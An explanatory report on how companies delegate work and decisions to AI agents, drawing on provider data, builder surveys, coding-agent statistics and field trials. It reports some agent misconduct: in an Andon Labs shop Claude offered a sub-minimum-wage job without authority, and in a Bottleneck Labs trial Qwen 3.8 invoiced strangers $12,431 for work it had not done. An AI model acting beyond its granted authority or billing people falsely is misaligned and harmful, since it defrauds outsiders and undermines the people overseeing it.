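Between November 2025 and February 2026, measured automation fell sharply among Anthropic's API customers. The trade publication PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how workflows are classified, so the drop isn't good evidence that companies were taking work back from AI.

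### The sellers' records

Each provider's records cover only its own customers. Chatterji and colleagues leave out other companies' models, personal accounts and software that firms build on OpenAI's API, where an automated lending system would probably run. ChatGPT Enterprise customers are also unusually large. Among American public companies, the median adopter had revenue of about $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million for other firms. Records from different assistants can also give different impressions of office work. Requests for information were much more common in Copilot than in work-related ChatGPT use, and requests for practical guidance were much less common, perhaps because Copilot can search a company's own documents.

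The providers also have a commercial interest in what they publish. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), which covers an earlier Economic Index, notes that Anthropic benefits from portraying its technology as revolutionary. Anthropic also benefits from showing that people keep agents under control, so its incentives don't all favor the same results. Outsiders can't check the results by rerunning the classifiers, because the messages are private.

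The records also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's sample of tool calls ends in early 2026, before most of the growth in Codex, and agents in late 2026 can work much longer without help. The 73% figure could now be considerably lower, or higher if newer customers are more cautious.

An organization that uses agents is better placed than its AI provider to learn whether staff or agents make its decisions. A bank, for example, has the loan files, the officers' notes, a list of refusals that staff reversed and the names of borrowers who stopped paying. If it matched these to its agents' logs, it could count the loans that no officer had studied. No AI company can do this from its own records.

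## How companies build and limit the agents they deploy

Companies rarely publish how their agents work, so much of what outsiders know about how companies limit them comes from the engineers who build them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 agents and survey answers about 86 agents, all in regular use or in pilots with real users. The data are from April to November 2025.

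Most builders kept their agents' work short and predictable. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Of the 20 interview cases, 16 followed workflows designed in advance. About 93% of the surveyed agents mainly served people rather than other software. Respondents could skip questions, so the figures on steps come from 60 systems and the figure on users from 67. Even if the sample were random, the 68% figure would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

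Pan and colleagues take the high share of human users as a sign that people can oversee agents directly. This is plausible for the 52% of agents that served a company's own employees, who can often ignore or correct a bad answer. It is less convincing for the 40% that served customers. A customer counts as a human user, but she can't overrule an agent that refuses her a refund. Limiting the number of steps an agent can take doesn't prevent this, because the agent could refuse the refund in its third step.

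Builders also limited what agents could access. Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access, so the agents could propose changes but not make them. Teams also wrote limits into prompts, a few of which exceeded 10,000 tokens. Restricting access is usually the stronger protection, because an agent that can reach the payment system might issue a refund despite an instruction not to.

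### A request for insurance approval

One of the interview cases is an agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. The designers fixed the stages and their order: the agent looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. Within each stage, the agent works on its own. If a nurse needs approval for a knee scan, for example, the agent might have to find the terms that apply to knee scans and judge whether the patient's records meet them, but it can't skip the medical review even if the case looks obvious.

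The designers also chose how cases reach a person. A language model scores the confidence of each answer, and experts receive the low-confidence answers plus a random sample of the rest. A model therefore helps to determine which of the agent's answers the experts see. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers get high scores, the experts check 5% of those, and 2% of them are wrong. There would be 16 errors among the 800, and the experts could expect to find fewer than one:

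800 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.8

The percentages are invented to illustrate what sampling can do. Over many months, the experts would learn roughly how often the agent makes mistakes but would catch few in time to help the patient. Nurses who use the answers might catch more.

The insurer still decides whether to pay, but a request the agent prepares badly may delay a patient's treatment. The team learns how accurate the agent is only through consequences such as these delays and financial losses, so it can't correct the agent quickly.

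### A sample from the leading edge

Pan and colleagues used their professional networks and events to recruit people who build agents. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and company policy determined whether a team could take part. The researchers describe the study as documenting the leading edge and offer it as qualitative evidence, not a fixed estimate of how common each practice is. The typical company in 2025 probably gave agents less freedom than these teams did, if it used agents at all.

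The findings are also old by the standards of late 2026. Many of the interviewed teams used Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 or OpenAI's o3, and newer agents can work on much longer tasks.

A more recent study, *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), found similar limits, though it covered only software development. It drew on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies. In seven companies, the most advanced practice in regular use was an AI assistant. Four used agents for specific tasks, and one used several agents that delegated work to each other. Nobody reported agents that built complete software from a general request. At four companies, experimental agents could do more than the agents in regular use. One of these companies, which worked under safety regulations, had agents that assessed the risks of malfunctions, but a person made the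 final evaluation.

EY found that 41% of leaders had agents making or approving material decisions. That could still be consistent with this caution if fixed workflows determined most of the outcome before the agents started.

### Agents alongside older automated decisions

Banks and insurers automated many decisions long before language models, using fixed rules and statistical scores. In *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*, Newsweek's AI editor, Mills (2026), reports how Maik Taro Wehmeyer, chief executive of the decision-software company Taktile, would combine these rules with agents. In an insurance claim, an agent would read the documents and match them to the customer's coverage. The insurer's existing rules would then settle routine claims, and staff would handle unusual ones. A ban on approving businesses in a particular country can remain a fixed rule, because the answer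 must be the same every time. An agent is more useful for interpreting an invoice in another language.

A claim could therefore go through without human review even though the language model never had permission to approve it. Counting this as an AI agent's decision would exaggerate the agent's formal authority. But the rule depends on facts the agent supplies, so counting it as a conventional automated decision could understate the agent's influence.

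Wehmeyer says the industry should worry most about an agent that "gets something wrong in a way that looks right". Suppose a bank has a rule against lending to any business whose yearly debt payments exceed 40% of its income. The bakery pays $60,000 a year on an income of $200,000, or 30%, so it should pass. But the agent overlooks one of the bakery's accounts and records an income of $140,000. That raises the ratio to 43%, and the bank refuses the loan. An auditor who checked only the rule would find nothing wrong.

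Older systems can make the same mistake if a clerk enters the wrong income, and a statistical score can be badly wrong about a whole group of borrowers. But faulty patterns in these systems are easier to reproduce and correct, because a fixed rule or score gives the same result whenever it receives the same data, while a language model may read the same file differently on two occasions.

Wehmeyer also warns that a company can automate a growing share of cases while approving more bad loans or paying claims it shouldn't. He recommends tracking approval rates and how often staff correct the agent, and testing it on past cases with known outcomes. His company sells software for this work, and he gives no results from a named bank or insurer. His account is therefore better evidence of how companies design these processes than of how well the processes work.

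### Shops and a café run by models

Experiments in which companies let models run small businesses give more detailed results. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a version of Claude that ran vending shops in the company's offices, with help from the AI safety company Andon Labs. Claude found products and suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers. It could not make payments, so a person had to check each purchase.

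The shop lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked Claude into selling at a loss. For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, added better tools, and required Claude to check prices and delivery times before making offers. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. Because Anthropic made these changes together, the improvement can't be attributed to the newer models alone. Anthropic concludes that "bureaucracy matters" and considers the required checks among the most effective changes.

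Anthropic had less success when it added a second agent as chief executive, whose approval Claude, the shopkeeper, needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of those cost the shop the full price of the item. The executive agent approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. It used the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses. Companies that use one model to supervise another may therefore get less protection than they expect.

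Neither agent objected to a contract to buy onions months later at a fixed price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claude, which had no authority to hire anyone, also offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent that used Google's Gemini. Mona had a budget of $21,000 and could hire staff and order supplies, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Mona secured permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. But it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and on some days it ordered bread too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. An Andon Labs employee suggested that old orders had dropped out of the model's context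 window, the amount of text it can consider at once.

The press described the café's finances very differently. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports revenue of more than $4,000 in the first 14 days. Landymore, writing about a week later, reports $5,700 in sales against more than $16,000 in spending, under a headline about Mona driving the café out of business. Part of the spending was for setting up the café, so neither set of figures shows whether it could make a profit.

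The hiring is stronger evidence of delegation. Mona rejected applicants it judged underqualified and hired two baristas. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent screened résumés, held phone interviews and made job offers on its own. These decisions were consequential for the applicants and correspond to the highest step of authority in the loan example.

Andon Labs had people review a dismissal at its San Francisco shop, a safeguard that the rejected applicants in Stockholm apparently didn't get. The headline of Stan (2026), *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, attributes the August dismissal to the shop's agent, Luna. According to Pandey (2026), *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Luna issued warnings and then recommended dismissal, but people reviewed the decision and carried it out. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna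 needed a reminder of the lateness policy it had written itself. The shop's workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay.

### Trials with less supervision

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each set up five online businesses. Each business had $1,000 and ran for 77 hours without human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The 15 businesses made 12 sales and lost $2,742 in total. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but made no sales.

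Most new businesses would probably lose money in their first three days, whoever ran them. Still, the results contrast with those from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which models run a simulated vending machine for a year. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra finished with an average balance of about $15,500. The simulation gives the model a business to run, so a good score doesn't show that it can invent a product and find real customers.

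Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar trial with worse behavior. Each model got $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. None earned revenue in 72 hours, but Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs immediately voided the invoices. They came to 41 times the agent's budget, so a spending limit alone would have done little to protect outsiders. Andon Labs' later test banned agents from contacting strangers to sell to them.

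### Which limits better models could remove

Builders most often cite reliability as their reason for limiting agents. Among 29 respondents to Pan and colleagues' survey, 38% ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their biggest challenge. Another 17% chose compliance and user trust, and 3% chose governance, which includes liability. Company lawyers might have answered differently, and many builders had already reduced their legal risk by offering agents only to employees.

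*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) argues that gaps in models' abilities help to explain why companies limit agents. If so, companies should loosen the limits as models improve. Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement might last as a deliberate part of the design. Both could be right about different decisions. In a simple calculation, a company saves money by dropping human review if

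p × L < c

where p is the probability of an error that a reviewer would have caught, L is the company's loss from the error, and c is the cost of a review. Suppose a review costs $5 and a better model cuts the error rate from 5% to 0.5%. For a refund on which an error costs $200, the expected loss falls from $10 to $1, so the company can drop the review. For a loan on which an error costs $20,000, it falls from $1,000 to $100, and the review is still worth paying for. The error rate would have to fall below 0.025% before that changed. Better models would therefore tend to remove review from small decisions long before large ones.

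The company would also have to know that the error rate was that low. Even a test that found no errors would need about 12,000 cases with known outcomes to give 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.025%. Past loans are an incomplete test because they show whether approved borrowers repaid, but not whether rejected applicants would have.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, sorted the tasks in 43 public agent benchmarks by field. They found that 1.4% of the tasks concerned management and 0.3% concerned legal work, although most work in both fields is digital. High scores on these benchmarks may therefore be weak evidence that a company can trust a model with contracts or budgets.

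Missing information is another obstacle that a more capable model can't remove by itself. One practitioner told Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues that comparing agents with developers was unfair because the agents "do not have all the information". A company may keep its records in several unconnected systems, and confidentiality rules may keep some of them on its premises. In five of Pan and colleagues' interview cases, having to work with existing systems and meet their security and compliance requirements limited what the agents could do. Better coding agents might make old software easier to replace, but a new model can also break an agent that worked. One team kept older models running alongside newer ones for this reason.

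Wehmeyer says a bank or insurer remains legally responsible for the final decision even if another company supplied the model. A better model could reduce wrongful refusals, but the bank would still be responsible for the rest.

Companies might stop reviewing an agent's decisions too early because they count only their own losses. If a bank's agent wrongly refuses a bakery a loan, the bakery may close, while the bank loses only the interest. Making the bank liable for more of the damage can correct this.

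## How much code AI writes, and who decides what gets built

Organizations have handed more work to language models in software than in any other field. Software engineering accounted for by far the most tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and several technology companies now say that AI writes most of their code. If AI is taking over decisions along with the work, this should appear in software before it does in lending or hiring.

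### What the companies have said

In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code (McKenna, 2024, *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI*). The share rose to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Pichai described this code as "AI-generated & approved by engineers" (Kanchwala, 2026, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*).

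The technology site MobileSyrup reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put the share of his company's code written by AI at 20–30% in 2025. Meta has set internal targets, and in one part of the company it expects 65% of engineers to write 75% of their code with AI in 2026. A target like this can encourage engineers to use AI whether or not it helps.

Anthropic's claims show how much the share of code written by AI can vary within one company. In autumn 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was "absolutely true" that AI wrote 90% of code within Anthropic. Asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he said the figure held on many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, concluded in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that only a minority of teams had reached 90%, and estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the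 lines merged across the company.

In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that AI had written 100% of his code for more than two months. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports the same claim from OpenAI. These statements describe individual engineers, who may be unusually keen users of the tools they build.

Anthropic reported in June that, across the company, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the production codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Its leaders put the share above 90% if they included scripts and experimental code, according to the news site The Decoder. A widely shared post misreported the 80% figure as the share of Anthropic's engineers who had "moved to agents". State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrects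 that claim. The figure measures how much code Claude wrote, not how many people use agents.

Anthropic reported that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". An agent can write longer code than a person would for the same task, which raises both the amount of code and AI's share of it.

### One week's code, five percentages

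Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that others can review before someone merges it into the shared code. Each pull request contains one or more commits, which are saved sets of edits. AI can contribute at any of these points, so its share of the work depends on what a company counts.

Take an invented team that makes payroll software and merges ten changes in a week, with 2,000 lines of equal length.

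- People typed six of the changes, totaling 400 lines, and accepted autocomplete suggestions for 100 of those lines.
- An agent wrote one change containing 1,200 lines of tests. Nobody edited it, and it went in under the agent's name.
- An agent drafted the other three changes, also totaling 400 lines. Developers rewrote 100 lines across two of them and left the third alone, then submitted all three under their own names.

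| What the company counts | Calculation | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Characters accepted from autocomplete | 100 ÷ 2,000 | 5% |
| Changes with an agent as the named author | 1 ÷ 10 | 10% |
| Changes that no person edited | 2 ÷ 10 | 20% |
| Changes that began as an agent's draft | 4 ÷ 10 | 40% |
| Merged lines that AI wrote | (100 + 1,200 + 300) ÷ 2,000 | 80% |

The company could truthfully report any of these numbers. Without the tests, AI's share of merged lines would have been 50%. The table also doesn't show who made the decisions, because a developer might have specified every test or just told the agent to "add some tests".

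Surveys define AI-written code differently again. The software company Sonar asked 1,149 technology professionals what share of their code in 2025 was "generated or significantly assisted" by AI. Their average estimate was 42%, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's 50% figure for autumn 2025 may measure something quite different, so the gap doesn't show that AI wrote a larger share of the code at Google.

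### Measurements from public repositories

Outside researchers can look for AI's style in the public projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trained a classifier to recognize this style, using human-written Python functions from 2018, before capable language models existed, and AI-written functions that did much the same things. The classifier was then run on 31 million functions written between 2019 and 2024. By the end of 2024, it attributed to AI over 30% of the functions that American developers wrote or substantially changed, compared with 23–24% in Germany and France. This method can find AI code that developers haven't disclosed, but it may become less reliable as people edit AI's code or newer models write differently.

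Coding agents leave clearer traces, such as configuration files and their names on commits. In *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues searched 128,018 active GitHub projects on February 21, 2026. They found agents' files, or references to them, in 12.1% of projects. Another 10.1% had no such files but had commits showing an agent's involvement, for a total of 22.2%.

Developers can switch these traces off, so the researchers also made a higher estimate. Only 61% of the projects with agents' files had visible agent commits. If the commit search missed the same share of agent users among the other projects, the true adoption rate would be 28.7%. A related study, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), had estimated 15–19% in mid-October 2025.

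A project counts as an adopter even if an agent wrote only one of its commits. Among active projects with agents' files and visible agent commits, about 24% had agents involved in more than a fifth of their commits, and 5% had them involved in more than half. Most adopters were far from handing all their coding to agents, though any hidden agent use would make these figures too low.

Other counts concern pull requests. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) searched one million repositories (stored software projects) for agents named as co-authors. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* tracks a sample of public pull requests. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) searched every commit in pull requests for infrastructure code, which sets up servers, networks and access rights. GitHub's *Octoverse*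 (2026) generally includes private repositories too. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026) summarizes the *Octoverse* results.

| Source | Pull requests counted | Period | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI World | An agent is a named co-author | October 2025 to May 2026 | 2% to 10% |
| Barrak and colleagues | Infrastructure code with any trace of an agent | May 2026 | 23% |
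| Amplifying | Public sample with an agent's mark | Up to September 27, 2026 | 32.5% |
| GitHub | An agent wrote the first draft | March to September 2026 | 17% to over 40% |

In May 2026, agents openly identified themselves in only 2–4% of the infrastructure pull requests. The rest of the 23% came from developers who submitted agents' work under their own names, so the agents' involvement was visible only in the commits. Counting only openly identified agents would have missed most of the activity.

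All the counts that cover more than one month show rapid growth. GitHub recorded 110 million agent-drafted pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. Its percentages imply that other pull requests increased too, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million. Either people also wrote many more pull requests themselves, or GitHub failed to identify some that agents drafted.

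### How people and Claude divide the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who makes the decisions in coding, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classed each one as planning (such as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) or execution (such as which files to change and what code to write). It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude.

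On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four rounds, and Claude took around ten actions per prompt, such as reading a file or running a command. It took about eight actions per prompt when people made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made most of the planning decisions.

The two percentages can't simply be averaged. In an invented session with 5 planning decisions and 20 execution decisions, people would make 7.5 of the 25 decisions, or 30%:

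0.7 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 7.5

Anthropic summarizes the division as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how to build it. The agent's decisions can matter as much as the people's decisions, so people may not control the outcome. Suppose a developer asks an agent to make payroll software round working time to the nearest quarter of an hour, and an employee works seven extra minutes on each of five days. If the software rounds each day separately, she gets no extra pay. If it rounds the weekly total of 35 minutes, she gets paid for 30. The developer didn't specify which method to use, so the agent's choice determines whether she is paid for the extra time.

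A long chain of actions does not necessarily mean that people have lost control. Claude took about 12 actions per prompt for users it rated as experts and five for novices. Users rated intermediate or higher had verifiable success, such as passing tests, in 28–33% of sessions, compared with 15% for novices. Experts may be able to delegate more because they know what to ask for and what to check. However, Claude judged expertise partly by how precisely people gave directions, so the rating may reflect clear instructions as well as knowledge of the field.

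The study leaves out non-interactive use, such as an agent that starts work whenever a customer reports a bug. Anthropic describes this use as a substantial share of activity. People probably make fewer decisions in such cases, so the published figures for people's share of decisions are likely too high for Claude Code as a whole. To illustrate with invented numbers, if non-interactive work included a third of all planning decisions and people made 40% of those, their overall share would be 60%, not 70%. However, a developer who sets up an agent to fix bugs has already made some of the planning decisions for every later run.

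It is also hard to tell who made a decision. If Claude offers several approaches and the user picks one without understanding how they differ, the decision is formally hers, but Claude may have real authority over it. Anthropic checked some of its labels against automatic records and found, for example, that more than 90% of sessions labeled as coding had changed some code. Such a check can confirm what kind of work was done, but not whose idea it was. Sessions may also be too long and complex for people to label reliably, which would leave no firm standard for judging the classifier.

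### Who reviews and merges agents' code

An agent's change usually takes effect only after someone merges it, so whoever can merge has a form of authority. Anthropic's engineers choose the work, review the changes and decide what to merge, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026). Pichai's phrase "approved by engineers" describes a similar arrangement at Google.

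*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides the best evidence from a large group of companies, using records of software work at 718 firms. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Review became a bottleneck, so faster coding did not fully translate into more finished software. These firms were evidently still reviewing code, but the bottleneck gives them a reason to review less.

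Reviews are less consistent in public repositories. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by agents. Most of the rest were reviewed only by AI, and people reviewed only about 16% of the total. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) also studied 33,596 agent pull requests and found that 71.5% were merged. If the two samples are the same, more than three-quarters of the merged changes had no human review on record.

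In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, people had reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of those by other people. This similarity suggests that the low review rate for agents' work reflects a less dramatic loss of human control than it would seem to on its own. Many projects don't record reviews, and a developer can read a change carefully and merge it without leaving a comment. However, about 26% of people's review comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% of their comments on human work.

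Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for changes written by humans. Developers may have become more careful after early experiments, but the number of unreviewed changes could still be rising because agents now submit many more.

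The result also depends on whether the developer who asked an agent for a change counts as an independent reviewer of it. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, that developer was the only person who examined the change. She is reviewing someone else's work if the agent is the author, but her own if the agent is only a tool. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' changes appear to get more independent review than people's changes if she is counted, and less if she isn't.

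Whether a change is merged can depend more on who has the power to merge it than on the quality of the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined five repositories, where someone other than the author approved 35% of agents' pull requests and 53% of people's. About 95% of the approved pull requests in each group were merged. Among those without approval, 61% of people's were merged, mostly by their own authors, compared with 12% of agents'. In one project, the same code deletion was merged when submitted under a person's name but stalled under a bot's.

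Barrak and colleagues found a similar pattern for GitHub's Copilot agent. Projects merged 87% of its infrastructure changes when a developer submitted them and 70% when the agent did. Developers may submit only the work they have checked or corrected, so the difference doesn't necessarily reflect bias against agents. Either way, an agent gains more influence when a developer who can merge code adopts its work.

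Companies can also use AI to review code. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that 45% of agents' pull requests were merged when only AI reviewed them, compared with 68% when only people did. AI review therefore didn't mean automatic acceptance in this sample. The rate may have been higher with human reviewers because they chose to review the changes they wanted to merge, while many of the rest interested nobody.

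Public projects are a poor guide to unreviewed changes inside companies, where customers or staff may depend on the software. The closest evidence is VentureBeat's small survey, in which about a third of organizations with autonomous agents let them make some changes to live systems without human review.

### Whether other work will follow software

Anthropic suggests that other office work may change in the way coding has. Writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20% of Claude Code sessions in seven months, and management, sales and legal occupations were among the fastest-growing groups of users outside software. People outside software achieved verified success in 29% of sessions that produced code, close to the 34% for software workers. Coding agents can spread into other professions without a separate product for each. A lawyer, for example, can now have an agent build a tool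 that checks contracts.

Code is unusually easy to delegate because a company can often test a change quickly and restore the previous version if something goes wrong, neither of which it can do when it closes a factory. A coding agent can also find much of the information it needs in the repository, whereas a manager deciding whom to promote may rely on conversations that nobody wrote down. These differences are good reasons to expect companies to delegate other work and decisions more slowly.

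Software also has an established step where someone can stop a change, with a record of who approved it. Many other decisions have no such step. A manager can copy an AI's advice into an email and send it without anyone else seeing a draft. So other fields could delegate less work to AI than software does and still have weaker checks on it.

Some software changes are also hard to reverse. In the infrastructure study, roughly a quarter of agents' pull requests that moved systems to another platform or removed parts of them might have destroyed stored data or similar resources. Restoring the old code wouldn't necessarily bring the data back. Another language model classified the pull requests, and Barrak and colleagues treat this result as tentative.

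Even if other work doesn't follow software's path, AI's role in software matters, mainly because so much other work runs on software. Whoever controls the code may also control the payments, records and machines that depend on it. A change to infrastructure code can grant someone access or open a network connection. About 24% of the agents' pull requests that extended existing infrastructure broadened permissions. The study didn't establish that agents broaden permissions more often than people do, but it shows that agents write code that determines what people and systems are allowed to do.

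The payroll example shows how this can multiply the effect of one decision. If the company has 1,000 employees who each work seven extra minutes a day, they lose 500 hours of pay a week, or 26,000 hours a year, when the software rounds by the day. The software makes 52,000 weekly pay calculations a year, yet a count of AI's decisions might include only the agent's original choice. The agent's tests would not reveal the problem if they used the same rounding.

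Writing code does not by itself give an agent control over it. The company can change the rounding rule as soon as someone notices it, and the software will keep running even if the agent that wrote it is unavailable. An agent would have more lasting control only if it could keep changing the software without effective review, or if people no longer understood the code well enough to change it.

In the writing that Agarwal and colleagues analyzed, developers worry about this loss of understanding, which the researchers call "comprehension debt". One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they hadn't written any code for about five months, but that person may still understand the code. The share of code written by AI doesn't measure understanding. A company could test it by asking its engineers to explain and repair an important system without AI.

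## What randomized field experiments found

A software company that counts the code AI wrote last month still doesn't know how much code its developers would have written without AI. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is unreliable, because the two groups usually differ in other ways. In a trial at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, for instance, the lowest-rated fifth of customer service workers used an AI assistant in 39% of their chats, while the highest-rated fifth used it in 18%. A manager who compared heavy users with light users could have seen worse service from the heavy users even if the assistant had helped everyone.

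Random assignment avoids this problem. If a company chooses by lot who gets the assistant, and the groups are large, the people with and without it should be similar in skill, enthusiasm and everything else that affects their work. Any later difference in their results comes from the assistant or from chance, and statisticians can estimate how large a difference chance would produce. A field experiment randomly assigns people in their real jobs, so its results also reflect the interruptions and old habits that a laboratory test leaves out.

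Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analyze three randomized trials of a coding assistant. They also estimate its effect without using the random assignment, by tracking developers who took up the assistant and comparing them with those who hadn't. At Microsoft, this comparison gave an 8% increase in completed work, while random assignment gave 27%. At the consultancy Accenture, the figures were 53% and 18%. The estimates from random assignment are imprecise, so chance could explain some of the differences. But the differences are in opposite directions, so a simple correction couldn't fix the non-random method.

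### Being offered a tool and using it

Companies can usually draw lots only for access. Some people who get access ignore the tool, and some people in the comparison group get hold of it anyway. Researchers therefore estimate two effects. The effect of the offer is the difference in average results between everyone who got access and everyone who didn't, whether or not they used the tool. The effect of use is what the tool did for the people who used it because they were offered it:

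effect of use = effect of the offer ÷ difference in take-up

Suppose an insurer offers an assistant to a random half of its claims handlers. Of those with the offer, 60% use it. Of the rest, 10% find a way to use it too, so the difference in take-up is 50 percentage points. If the group with the offer closes 10% more claims, the effect of use is 20%:

10% ÷ 0.5 = 20%

The offer changed the behavior of only half the group, so that half must account for the whole difference.

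The calculation assumes that the offer affected output only through use of the tool. If managers also gave the chosen handlers a lighter workload, the estimate would include the effect of that workload. The calculation also assumes that the offer put nobody off using the tool. The 20% applies only to people who would use the tool if offered it but not otherwise. The 40% who ignored the offer may have had good reason to think the tool wouldn't help them.

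At Alibaba, having access to the assistant had a much smaller effect than using it. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Action* that access cut the time needed to identify a customer's problem by 7.9%, while use cut it by an estimated 27.6%. On an average day, workers with access used the assistant's suggestions in 28.7% of their chats. The estimate for use is for a worker who goes from never using the suggestions to using them in every chat, which only about 6% of those with access did. Another 18% never used the assistant, and their results didn't change significantly, which supports the assumption that access without use had no effect.

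A company deciding how many licenses to buy needs to know the effect of offering the tool, since it can't count on everyone using it. The effect of using the tool is a better guide to how work might change once people rely on AI. Comparing the effect of offering a tool in one trial with the effect of using a tool in another could make the second tool look several times better even if the two were identical.

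### How much time AI saved

Alibaba ran its trial for four weeks in January and February 2024, with 5,940 workers who had less than a year in the job. They answered customers' questions about refunds, returns and repairs by text, often in several chats at once. Customers reached them only after a chatbot had failed to solve the problem. Alibaba gave 2,895 of the workers an assistant, based on its Qwen language models, that suggested a diagnosis and a solution. Access to the assistant sped up diagnosis but shortened whole chats by only 1.1%, or about five seconds. An average chat lasted nearly eight minutes, and identifying the problem took about half a minute of that.

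Software developers gained more in the trials that Cui and colleagues analyze, which ran in 2022 and 2023 at Microsoft (1,746 developers), Accenture (320) and an unnamed electronics manufacturer (3,054). The companies gave randomly chosen developers early access to GitHub Copilot, which then only completed code as people typed. Across the three companies, developers who used it finished 26% more pull requests a week. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%. The estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero.

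Accenture abandoned a fourth trial after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Cui and colleagues had to guess who had used the assistant. They estimated that it cut pull requests by 39%, but this estimate was also too imprecise to rule out no effect. Including this trial would lower the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

In a better-known trial, experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 developers had worked on large public projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

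The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. If people can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down, surveys that ask workers or managers to estimate time savings are weak evidence.

Several differences could explain why the two sets of trials disagree. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, which can rise when developers split the same work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues measured the time spent on tasks that developers had defined before randomization. Their participants also knew the code extremely well and worked on projects that had strict standards and averaged more than a million lines of code, so AI had less to offer them than a newcomer. The trial had only 16 participants, so it is hard to say how far its result applied to other developers, even in early 2025.

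#### A second trial that developers didn't want to join

METR, the research organization behind the 19% result, began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks now took 18% less time when they could use AI. The 47 new developers' tasks took 4% less time. Both results are also consistent with a slowdown of up to 9%.

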